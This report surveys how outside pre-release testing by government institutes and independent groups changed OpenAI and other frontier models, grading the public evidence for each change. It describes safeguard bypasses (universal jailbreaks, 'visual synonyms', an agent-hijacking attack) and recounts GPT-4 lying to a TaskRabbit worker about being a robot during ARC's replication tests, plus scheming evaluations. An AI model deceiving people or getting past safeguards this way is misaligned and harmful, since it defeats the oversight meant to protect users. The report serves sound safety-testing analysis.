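# What external testing before release has changed in frontier AI models

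## What is external testing before release, and what counts as a change?

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The companies that train and release them, called developers, often let outsiders test a new model before customers or the public can use it. This is usually called pre-deployment testing. These external testers are government institutes, independent research organisations and experts whom the developer recruits individually. They look mainly for severe risks: whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it can act for long periods without supervision, whether it deceives people, and whether its safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures meant to prevent harmful use or behaviour, either through the model's training or through systems around the model.

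OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Governments joined after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where several countries and the leading AI companies recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit. The institute, renamed the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, reported in 2024 that it had tested a frontier model before deployment.

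*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists three reasons for developers to use outside testers: to check the developer's own tests and reasoning, to examine the same safety claims by different methods, and to supply expertise the developer lacks. When an outside test confirms the developer's own result, there may be no reason to change anything, so a launch that goes ahead unchanged does not by itself show that the testing failed.

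### Who the external testers are

UK AISI runs the widest range of tests of any government tester. It tests whether models help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, how far they can act autonomously, how they affect individuals and society, and how easily an attacker can defeat their safeguards. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) says that the institute is not a regulator, does not aim to designate any system as "safe", and is not responsible for a developer's release decision.

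Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by November 2026 was called CAISSI. This report uses "CAISI" for all three. It focuses on national security: cyber capabilities, chemical and biological capabilities, and more recently the security of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer for their user. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

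Developers' documents often mention two independent organisations, METR and Apollo Research. METR measures autonomous capability, including how long a task a model can complete alone and how well it does AI research. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model hides its aims or deceives the people overseeing it. OpenAI described this division of labour for its o1 model in a submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Anthropic names UK AISI, CAISI and METR among its outside evaluators. More specialised groups include SecureBio, which built a test of practical virology knowledge, and Irregular, which OpenAI uses for cybersecurity testing.

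For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI recruited a panel of biology specialists to try their own scenarios on a helpful-only model, a version that answers even harmful requests. The specialists then scored how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

Most of this access has rested on voluntary agreements. The US institute signed its first ones with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and NIST said the institute planned to give both companies feedback on potential safety improvements. The agreements let the institute advise the companies but gave it no power to block a launch. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and referred to "voluntary product improvements". A spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House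 pivots toward safety* (2026) that the earlier partnerships continued under updated terms.

An executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), kept to the same principle. Developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, and nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The administration finalised the resulting framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. In Europe, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for its signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*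 that the code leaves "appropriate" largely undefined.

### The usual sequence

Testing starts when the developer shares a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during development. The checkpoint may differ from the version the public later gets. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a survey that testers of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as final launch candidates. In the o1 system card, OpenAI wrote only that the American and British institutes had tested "a version of" the model. Developers also often reduce or remove the safeguards on the copy they share, because testers learn little about what a model could do if it refuses to answer.

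The testers then run two broad kinds of test. Capability tests measure what the model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a practice network. Safeguard tests measure whether an attacker can get past the protections, often by red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. If an attack gets past a safeguard, the developer can work on repairing the weakness it exposed. After a high capability score, which doesn't identify a specific flaw to fix, the developer may need to strengthen the safeguards or limit who gets the model, or may need to do nothing if the protections already suffice.

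The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of testing. The first uses automated question sets and tasks, and takes one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. If the results show a worrying rise in capability, staff spend another week or two on manual work, such as developing new attacks. For the most serious cases, the institute uses full expert red teaming and may also run trials of how much the model helps human volunteers, which can take several weeks. Because a launch may be close, the institute designs its experiments and drafts the format of its report before it receives the model. People disagree about whether testers get enough time.

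Next, the testers report to the developer. In the joint American and British test of o1, the two institutes had access for a limited period and, according to NIST, shared their findings with OpenAI before the public release in December 2024. The developer may respond by fixing a flaw, asking for more tests, disputing the result or changing nothing. Sometimes the testers attack each repaired version in turn.

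The developer alone then decides whether to release. Most large developers have a safety framework, which is a set of published rules linking test results to safeguards and release decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve such frameworks, nine of which include conditions under which the company would halt a deployment. In making its decision, the developer considers external findings alongside results from its own, usually much larger, set of tests.

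Finally, the developer publishes a system card, its report on the model's capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards. The card may or may not summarise what outsiders found. The o1 card left out the two institutes' results, which the institutes published themselves. Testers' own reports can also come out later than the card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September and includes sections on tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. The institute's own report on tests it ran before the model's public release, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), followed on 28 September, more than three weeks later.

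### Five things a finding can change

A developer can act on an external finding in five ways, which differ in cost and in how easily an outsider can observe them.

After external testing, a developer can change the model's training, for instance by training it further to refuse a kind of request that testers got it to answer. This alters the model itself, and outsiders rarely see it happen.

External testing can change the safeguards around the model, such as account bans, monitoring, and classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that detect and block harmful requests or answers. Retraining a classifier changes a safeguard but not the main model. System cards and company posts do not always distinguish safeguard changes from model changes, and a phrase such as "we strengthened our mitigations" can refer to either.

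The developer can also change who gets access. In a restricted release, only selected and vetted users receive the model. A finding might also lead the developer to withhold one feature and launch the rest.

A change of release date is the easiest change to notice, but it is among the hardest to attribute to external testing. Companies also move launches for commercial and technical reasons, and they seldom announce a date early enough for outsiders to know that it has slipped.

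Lastly, a finding can change what the developer publishes about the risk. For example, OpenAI adversarially retrained its open-weight model gpt-oss, which anyone can download and modify, to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and asked outside assessors to review the method. OpenAI says that their recommendations changed the final procedure, and that the paper and system card list which ones it adopted and why it rejected the others. The review improved the evidence about the model's risk, which is a weaker kind of change than a new safeguard, although better evidence could lead to one later.

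### Testing before and after release

External testing continues after release. UK AISI tests released models to see how they perform in ordinary use and to set a baseline for their successors. But a flaw that testers find after release cannot have influenced the decision to release the model, and many accounts of successful testing mix findings from before and after release.

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows how easily this happens. Early access to the product helped CAISI's staff understand how the system worked. They later attacked the released version and found two vulnerabilities that, combined with a trick for hijacking the agent, could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Government testing led to this improvement, and the early access probably contributed. But the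 fix changed a product already in use, so it isn't evidence on whether testing can alter a launch.

Other accounts leave the timing unclear. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists several weaknesses that government testers found in the company's classifiers "both before and after deployment", without dating each one. NIST's total of more than 40 CAISI evaluations by May 2026 also includes both released and unreleased models. Such figures measure how much testing takes place, but not how often it affected a release.

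### Four levels of evidence

Some claims that testing changed something are much better documented than others. The scale below, which is this report's own and not an industry standard, grades how well each change is publicly documented. A minor fix can therefore rank above a major one if the tester wrote about it more fully.

| Level | What the public record contains | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
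| 1 | A published finding, with no stated change | Whether anyone acted on it |
| 2 | The developer's statement that the finding led to a change | Whether the change was as described, and whether it worked |
| 3 | The tester's confirmation of the change, in its own words | Whether it works in the version that customers use |
| 4 | The tester's published retest of the released version | Whether it withstands attacks that the tester did not try |

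Suppose an invented company, Northgate, plans to launch a model on 1 June. In early May an external tester finds a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards across a whole class of harmful requests. It works in eight attempts out of ten. If the tester publishes that figure and neither side mentions a response, the case is at level 1, even if Northgate fixed the problem. If Northgate writes in its system card that it retrained a classifier because of the finding, the case is at level 2. It is at level 3 if the tester writes that it saw the new classifier stop the technique on a trial version in late May. If the tester repeats the attack on the public model in June and publishes the result, the case is at level 4, whether the attack now works once in ten attempts or still works eight times. If the launch also slipped to 15 June and nobody explained why, the classifier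 change would keep its level, but that level would not apply to the delay.

Real statements do not always fit these levels neatly. OpenAI reported in 2025 that UK AISI believed OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse had become substantially stronger. That is still level 2, because the developer is relaying the tester's opinion. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI welcomed the collaboration but referred readers to the companies' own posts for the details. NIST went a little further and attributed "concrete security improvements" to CAISI's research and evaluations, but it also referred readers to those posts. NIST's statement is the weakest form of level 3, because the agency endorses the claim of cause and effect but does not describe a specific fix.

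Level 4 also requires testing the right version of the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) appeared in December, after both models had launched, but the institute had tested them with their cyber safeguards disabled. It warned that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment. Such a test gives good evidence about capability but can't show whether a repaired safeguard works.

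The upper levels depend on testers being able to publish. OpenAI's contracts require outside assessors to get its written approval before publishing work on its unreleased models, and CAISI has stopped publishing its research. A low level may therefore be due to a confidentiality clause or an agency's decision not to publish as much as to a developer's inaction.

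## What did OpenAI's system cards from GPT-4 to GPT-4o credit to outside testers?

OpenAI has used outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, according to its paper *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). Four of its system cards from 2023 and 2024 describe this work in some detail. They cover GPT-4, its image-reading version GPT-4V, DALL·E 3, and GPT-4o, which can hold a spoken conversation. OpenAI credited the testers with helping to make each product safer, but seldom said which finding led to which safeguard.

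### GPT-4: more than 50 experts and two versions of the model

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, began recruiting outside experts the same month, and released the model in March 2023. More than 50 experts took part, according to the *GPT-4 System Card*. Their fields included chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and education. OpenAI acknowledged that the experts typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its way of finding them probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

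The experts tested early versions of the model and later ones whose safeguards were still in development. OpenAI did not report that any of the experts tested the version it released. Its own staff ran adversarial tests on that version on 10 March 2023, four days before the launch.

Much of the card compares "GPT-4-early", which was trained to follow instructions but had minimal safeguards, with "GPT-4-launch", the released version, which was trained further to be helpful and harmless. OpenAI printed pairs of answers to the same prompt. When asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, the early version offered hypothetical examples and the launch version refused. OpenAI wrote that it had cherry-picked these pairs, so they show what kind of behaviour changed but not how often.

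The card gives some rates, but most compare GPT-4 with the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. On a standard set of prompts, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was also a more capable model, so these differences don't isolate the effect of the new safeguards, let alone the experts' contribution to them.

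OpenAI used the experts' prompts in GPT-4's training. To teach the model when to refuse, OpenAI used GPT-4 itself as a grader. The grader used a written rubric to classify each response, for example as a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal or disallowed content. OpenAI then rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering safe ones. Most of the prompts came from users who had consented to the use of their traffic. OpenAI added prompts from its red teamers, AI models and existing datasets, but did not publish how many came from each source.

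OpenAI described general training to refuse dangerous requests but tied no specific safeguard to two other findings, so both are at level 1 of the evidence scale. Weapons experts compared GPT-4 with search engines and found that it sometimes shortened their research by several hours without making it less accurate. Another tester connected the model to tools for searching the chemical literature, planning syntheses and checking suppliers' catalogues, and used it to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. The tester ordered one of the proposed chemicals and received it at home, although the supplier had asked for a university or laboratory address.

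The card also thanks Shane Jones, a software engineer outside OpenAI, for a discovery made after the launch. He was the first to report publicly that GPT-4 would accept some image requests in Morse code that it refused in English. The images came from DALL·E 3, whose own card dates from October 2023, so this passage must have been added later. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which contains the card, went through six versions, the last in March 2024. The current card includes the discovery among the launch material without a date.

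### The Alignment Research Center's test of autonomous replication

OpenAI also gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC tested for autonomous replication, an AI system's ability to gather resources and copy itself without human help. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same team, argued that systems with this ability could have wide-reaching consequences that are hard to anticipate.

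ARC placed GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code, write out its reasoning and hand subtasks to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether this program, running on a cloud server with a little money and an account with a language-model service, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source model on a new server, and hiding traces of the program's activity. In one task, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

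ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating autonomously. But it could not fine-tune the model (train it further on such tasks), and it never had access to the version that OpenAI released. The released version could take in more text at once and in some cases solved problems better, which OpenAI noted was relevant to some of the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that ARC would still need to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, "before a reliable judgement" of the launch model's risky capabilities was possible.

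OpenAI released the model without those further experiments. The card records no safeguard, delay or restriction resulting from ARC's work. The result was reassuring, but by OpenAI's account it did not settle the question for the released model.

### GPT-4V: red-team examples become training data

Of the four cards, OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) most clearly links outside testing to a safeguard. The link concerns "ungrounded inferences", which are conclusions that the image and the user's text don't support, such as a guess at someone's personality from a photograph. Red teamers tested for these inferences. When a prompt asked early versions of the model to choose between options and explain the choice, the answers often contained stereotypes.

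OpenAI had people review examples from its red-teaming campaigns, then trained the model to refuse such requests when they concerned people. In internal tests afterwards, the model refused 100% of these requests, but OpenAI gave no earlier refusal rate for comparison. Its before-and-after figures measure only the style of the refusals. The share written in OpenAI's preferred short, concise form rose from 7.5% to 50%.

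A second set of figures in the same passage is unrelated to the red teamers' work. OpenAI taught the model to refuse illicit requests that combined words and images by replacing harmful words in its existing text prompts with pictures, such as a knife in place of "kill". The trained model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice, and the share of refusals in the preferred style rose from 44.4% to 72.2%.

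Besides the red teamers, more than a thousand outsiders used GPT-4V early, over three months in a developer trial. OpenAI studied samples of their traffic from July and August 2023 and wrote that this data had also helped it refine its tests, its models and the surrounding system.

### DALL·E 3: a trial with users gets most of the credit

DALL·E 3 had a similar early trial. The most precise before-and-after figures in OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) are for a safeguard against images of public figures, which OpenAI credited mainly to that trial. Among more than 100,000 requests, OpenAI found about 3,500 images of public figures. The system sometimes produced them even when the request didn't name the person, which OpenAI described as "consistent with" its red teaming. OpenAI responded with more refusals, a longer list of blocked names and a classifier that removed such images after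 they were generated.

OpenAI then tested the changes on 500 artificial prompts that asked for public figures. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the early version's images and in none of the launch version's. OpenAI also ran the launch version on 500 prompts from the trial that were especially likely to produce public figures, and about 0.7% still did. It published no early-version result for this second set.

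Sexual content is the other area where testing and safeguards are connected. Adversarial testing of early versions exposed a weakness to "visual synonyms", harmless words that produce an image the filters should stop, such as "red liquid" instead of "blood". OpenAI concluded that filtering the user's words was not enough alone, and it used several layers of protection, including a new classifier that examined every finished image. On a set of prompts designed to draw out unrequested sexual imagery, the rate of such imagery "dropped to 0.7%" at launch, but OpenAI did not publish the earlier rate.

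Red teamers tested whether the system could forge official documents, and the card includes its attempt at a Missouri birth certificate for an invented person. OpenAI noted in the caption that the current system refuses this prompt, but didn't say whether the refusal resulted from the testers' report or from a broader filter.

### GPT-4o: four phases of testing, partly after the first launch

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outsiders from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages, tested GPT-4o. They worked in four phases from early March to late June 2024. In the first phase, ten people tested early checkpoints in single exchanges. In the second, 30 tested checkpoints with early safeguards. In the third, 65 tested improved safeguards, and OpenAI planned to use the results for further improvements. In the fourth, 65 tested final candidates in the iPhone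 app, under conditions close to ordinary use.

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, according to a copy of the announcement on Longterm Wiki, and released the text model before the voice product. The testing therefore continued for more than a month after the text model's launch, and findings from those weeks could affect only the voice product.

METR and Apollo Research also did their evaluations in the GPT-4o card after the model's text release. METR ran the model on 86 tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and found no significant increase in autonomous capability over GPT-4. Apollo Research judged it unlikely that GPT-4o was capable of catastrophic scheming. OpenAI called this work an additional "layer of validation" and reported no change as a result. Such evaluations sometimes take place before release. In September 2026, METR published a summary of a pre-deployment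 evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

OpenAI published scores for an early version and the deployed version on three kinds of voice request. A score of 1.00 means correct behaviour every time.

| Behaviour | Early version | Deployed version |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to identify a speaker from their voice | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Answering when it should, as with a famous quotation | 0.70 | 0.83 |
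| Handling questions about a speaker's traits correctly | 0.60 | 0.84 |

A model that refused everything would score 1.00 on the first row and zero on the second. GPT-4o improved on both, so its higher refusal score did not come from refusing indiscriminately, though the deployed version still wrongly refused about one legitimate request in six. The third row combines two rules. The model should refuse to guess at things a voice cannot reveal, such as intelligence, and answer cautiously about things a voice might reveal, such as an accent.

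The best-known safeguard for GPT-4o's voice dealt with the model starting to imitate the user's voice, which happened in rare cases during testing. The web edition of OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) includes a recording in which the model exclaims "No!" and then continues in a voice similar to the red teamer's.

OpenAI added two protections. It trained the model on examples that used only preset voices, which it had created with voice actors. It also built a separate classifier that checks the audio as the model generates it. If the speaker doesn't match the chosen preset voice, the classifier blocks the audio and the conversation ends. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every "meaningful" deviation, a term the company did not define. Its precision in English was 0.96, so about four in every hundred alarms were false. The model could still slip into another voice, but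 the classifier prevents the user from hearing much of it.

### How OpenAI turns a finding into a safeguard

The cards give few details about what happens between a tester's report and a change to the product. Ahmad and colleagues describe the steps more fully in a 2024 OpenAI paper.

Red teamers usually record each finding as a prompt and the model's response, with a category, a rating of the risk and notes on how they reached it. OpenAI's staff then check whether an existing policy covers the example and whether the response violates it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or to change the behaviour they want from the model. The company makes these decisions, though Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers may disagree with the company about what is acceptable.

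Staff can then turn the testers' prompts into an automated test that they can easily rerun on later versions. For DALL·E 3, red teamers had found gaps involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI used some of their prompts as seeds and had GPT-4 write similar ones. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether ChatGPT refused each bad request, or rewrote it sufficiently, before it reached the image generator. This account gives the red teamers more credit than the DALL·E 3 card did a year earlier. In that card, OpenAI named user data from the trial and GPT-4's artificial prompts as the two main sources for its tests, but did not mention that red teamers' prompts had seeded any of them.

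An automated test makes a model safer only if staff act on the results. They can see where a version fails, adjust the training or the filters, and run the test again. OpenAI therefore makes several decisions between an outsider's discovery and the finished safeguard, and the outsider may see none of them.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that models change quickly, so red teaming findings from one version may no longer apply to the next. They also write that red teaming needs to be paired with "externally specified thresholds" and accountability for the risks it uncovers. GPT-4o had to meet thresholds before release, but they came from OpenAI's own safety framework.

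### Three kinds of credit

OpenAI credits outside testers in three ways. It sometimes says their findings motivated an evaluation or further research, and sometimes that their prompts supplied training data. In a few cases, it connects their work to a specific safeguard. The table draws on both the system cards and the 2024 paper.

| Release | Motivated an evaluation or research | Supplied training data | Led to a safeguard |
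|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Safety research and repeated testing; tests of encoded text | Red teamers' prompts, mixed with other sources | General retraining and monitoring, with no single finding named |
| GPT-4V | No specific claim | Reviewed examples of ungrounded inferences | Refusal of ungrounded inferences about people |
| DALL·E 3 | Prompts that seeded automated tests | No specific claim | Stronger defences against visual synonyms, though perhaps for DALL·E 2; filters for public figures, credited mainly to the user trial |
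| GPT-4o | "Several quantitative evaluations" | Possibly, through artificial data based on testers' insights | Protections against unapproved voices |

Red teamers discovered that GPT-4 could read and write Base64, a way of representing data as ordinary characters. This led OpenAI to study whether one model could encrypt or compress a text and another could decode it. For GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that insights from red teaming helped it generate artificial data "in some cases", but did not say whether it used that data to train the model or only to test it.

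The claim about visual synonyms is stronger in the paper than in the card. Ahmad and colleagues write that red teamers found the technique and that OpenAI reinforced its defences before deployment, which would be a direct case of testing changing a product before release. However, they refer to "DALL-E systems" and cite a document about DALL·E 2, the 2022 predecessor, so it isn't certain which launch they mean.

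The voice protections can be credited to outside testers with more confidence. Ahmad and colleagues write that red teaming uncovered the unintended voice imitation, and that the resulting data "informed" both the safeguards and the tests for them. But outsiders were probably not the only cause. OpenAI already knew from Voice Engine, an earlier speech tool, that generated voices could help impostors, and it had an obvious product reason to keep the assistant in the voice the user had selected.

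All of these credits come from OpenAI, so none is above level 2. The most common credit, that a finding motivated an evaluation, is also the weakest.

### What the before-and-after figures measure

The improvement from an early version to the deployed one reflects all the work OpenAI did in between. For GPT-4o this included training on refusals and on a wide range of voices, as well as the company's own testing. Outside testers contributed to some of this work, but the scores in the table above don't show how much of the improvement was due to them.

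To measure that share, OpenAI would need a third version, trained in the same way but without the red teamers' material. If that version correctly refused to identify speakers 95% of the time, the material would account for 3 of the 15 percentage points between the early version's 83% and the deployed version's 98%. If it did so only 85% of the time, the material would account for 13 points, and the published figures are consistent with either result.

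OpenAI published no breakdown of how much its outside testers contributed to improvements, though the DALL·E 3 card shows that an improvement can be broken down by cause. The card reports how well OpenAI's classifier for sexual images performed after each successive change, on a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. On images from the user trial, the score began at 63.7. Better training settings raised it to 73.9, cleaner labels to 81.1, more cleaned data to 82.6, and artificial images with only a small offensive area to 85.1. None of these steps consisted of adding red teamers' findings. On a test set named "redteam2", the first classifier already scored 98.4, and the last one scored 98.8.

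OpenAI trained GPT-4V on examples from its red-teaming campaigns and then measured a 100% refusal rate in internal tests. It did not say how much the test prompts differed from the training examples. If they were similar, the score would be weak evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar kinds of requests.

The figures could also understate what outsiders did. Someone who discovers an unexpected problem, such as the voice imitation, may contribute more than someone who supplies a thousand prompts about a known one, even if OpenAI's engineers build the entire fix. OpenAI's general statements suggest a mixed effort. In its announcement of GPT-4, quoted by the programmer Willison (2023), OpenAI credited the model's final form to "lessons from our adversarial testing program as well as ChatGPT". In a safety update the following year, it wrote that it had used outside experts' lessons about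 GPT-4o to build evaluations from weaknesses in earlier checkpoints, which again describes help with measurement.

The PDF and web editions of the GPT-4o system card give different rates at which the deployed version avoided unsafe answers. The rates are 0.95 for text and 0.93 for audio in the PDF, and 0.99 and 1.0 in the web edition.

### Risks that remained at launch

OpenAI did not present any of these products as fully safe. The GPT-4 system card includes jailbreaks that worked on the launch version. One of the most effective put its instructions in the system message, the text a developer uses to set the model's behaviour. The model also still made up facts and reproduced social biases. OpenAI had built and tested its safeguards mostly in English, and warned that they might work less well in other languages.

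One remaining risk that OpenAI saw was that GPT-4's launch would push competitors to cut corners. It recruited expert forecasters to study the problem. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this risk, as would quieter publicity, but OpenAI went ahead with the launch in March.

With GPT-4V, some red-team findings led to warnings instead of fixes. Medically trained testers found that the model could answer the same question about a scan correctly once and wrongly another time, and could confuse the patient's left and right sides. OpenAI said the model was unfit for any medical function. OpenAI also added refusals for some hateful content but acknowledged they were incomplete. The model usually refused when a user named a well-known hate group, but it could fail to refuse when the names or symbols were less known.

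DALL·E 3 could still produce convincing pictures of events that never happened. Red teamers found they could get around refusals, or make an unconvincing image more believable, by asking for a particular style, such as grainy security-camera footage. OpenAI was still developing ways to flag photorealistic images for review and to detect whether a picture came from DALL·E 3.

OpenAI listed several weaknesses in GPT-4o for which safeguards were new or unfinished. Background noise, echoes and interruptions could make the model's safety behaviour less reliable. Red teamers got it to repeat false information and conspiracy theories aloud, and some feared that an emotional voice would make these more persuasive. OpenAI also saw early users, including red teamers, speak to the model as if they had formed a bond with it. One said, "This is our last day together." The company planned to study emotional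 reliance further but named no safeguard against it.

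## Which safeguards were rebuilt after government testers broke them?

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of how UK AISI and CAISI had broken through their safeguards, what kinds of weakness the testers found, and what the companies did about them. OpenAI's early system cards had seldom linked an outside tester's finding to a particular fix. Its cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 added further cases in 2026, mostly involving protections against cyberattacks.

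### OpenAI's biological safeguards, May to August 2025

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web, runs code and acts on websites for its user. GPT-5 followed in August. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it applied the safeguards that its safety framework requires for a model with that ability.

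OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes these safeguards as a series of layers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with biological weapons and to withhold detailed practical help on biology that could be used for good or harm. A fast classifier checked whether a conversation concerned biology. If it did, a slower AI monitor checked whether the answer was safe to show. OpenAI also scanned conversations for people seeking help with a biological threat, so that it could ban them.

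UK AISI had much more access than an ordinary attacker would, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). It received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models and OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse. It could also read the monitor's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning the monitor writes before reaching a decision. OpenAI switched off some protections during the tests, including account bans, so that the institute could examine parts of the system separately. OpenAI noted that malicious users without this access would find some of the failures much harder to discover.

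The institute would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the institute would attack again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special test versions in response to the institute's results. The work continued through both launches, and OpenAI described it as an ongoing collaboration not tied to either one.

UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to three kinds of fix:

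- **Product engineering.** The institute found configuration flaws that let malicious content enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. OpenAI changed the product's configuration to close these gaps. Better classifiers alone might not have helped, because a classifier cannot block content that never reaches it.
- **Policy enforcement.** OpenAI corrected faults in how its systems enforced its rules, but gave no example.
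- **Classifier training.** OpenAI trained its classifiers further on particular weaknesses. It also tested and improved its monitors against a set of universal jailbreaks that the institute had found, some by hand and some with automated attacks.

OpenAI did not say how many reports led to each kind of fix, or whether any led to none.

According to the earlier ChatGPT Agent card, UK AISI found seven universal attacks over four rounds of attacks and patches. The first rounds targeted an older model, o3, with an earlier set of safeguards, but the attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. In the card, published on 17 July, OpenAI wrote that it had patched all seven, so the patches came before the launch. OpenAI still planned to give the institute the updated system for further testing, and the card contains no independent check of the patches. The September account doesn't give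 a separate result for the seven attacks either.

According to that account, UK AISI did think the full system had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, developing a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI argued that a real attacker would probably be banned before finishing. UK AISI had worked with bans switched off, so its attacks did not test this directly. OpenAI tested enforcement separately by sending two days of red-team traffic through its review process, and its staff banned every red teamer active on those days.

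OpenAI counted more than 5,000 hours of safeguard testing behind these launches in addition to UK AISI's work, across three campaigns, so the improvement between May and August cannot all be credited to the institute. But the institute found the seven attacks and the configuration flaws, and OpenAI stated that it changed the system in response to them.

### What private testers found in ChatGPT Agent

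OpenAI also recruited 16 experienced red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. They tried to obtain information that would help with a representative step towards a biological weapon, using a pre-release version of the product. They made a submission whenever they believed that one or more conversations, taken together, were unsafe.

The testers made 110 such submissions. They also flagged 69 others that they thought were safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the model had been too cautious about harmless biology. Of the 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk. The testers chose what to submit, so these figures do not show how often their attacks succeeded.

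OpenAI dealt with each of the 16 findings before deployment, either by changing the moderation or the product, or by deciding after manual review that its policy allowed the content. It did not say how many led to a safeguard change. Such a review can be legitimate, since an answer may score as risky on a rubric even though the policy allows it. But it also means OpenAI decided which of the experts' most serious findings counted as failures.

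FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT Agent. It found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which defeated some layers of safeguards but not all. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. It also concluded that ChatGPT Agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested comparably. OpenAI reported no specific change in response to the three vulnerabilities, so they remain at level 1 of the evidence scale.

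OpenAI also built a difficult test for its monitor that included jailbreaks an earlier version had missed. The newer monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content, and about a third of its alarms were false. The test also contained borderline cases, and OpenAI published only the combined score, so the figures don't show whether the newer monitor caught all the old jailbreaks.

### CAISI's attack on the released ChatGPT Agent

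CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but attacked the released product, so OpenAI's fix came too late to affect the launch.

CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, both traditional software flaws. Its team at first thought they were useless to an attacker because the product's other protections stood in the way. The team then got past those protections by adding an AI hijacking attack, in which an attacker gets an agent to follow malicious instructions instead of its user's. The complete attack worked about half the time. A sophisticated attacker could have taken over the session and, in some circumstances, impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the vulnerabilities.

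A conventional security review might have dismissed the two software flaws as unexploitable, and testing the model alone would not have found them. OpenAI credited the discovery to the team's combined expertise in cybersecurity and AI.

OpenAI's fix took one day, compared with months of work on biological safeguards, but the two tasks differ. Engineers can often close a software flaw with a specific correction, whereas an attacker may be able to reword or disguise a jailbreak after the company blocks the first version. OpenAI did not report how often CAISI's attack worked after the fix.

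### Anthropic's classifiers: several patches and one redesign

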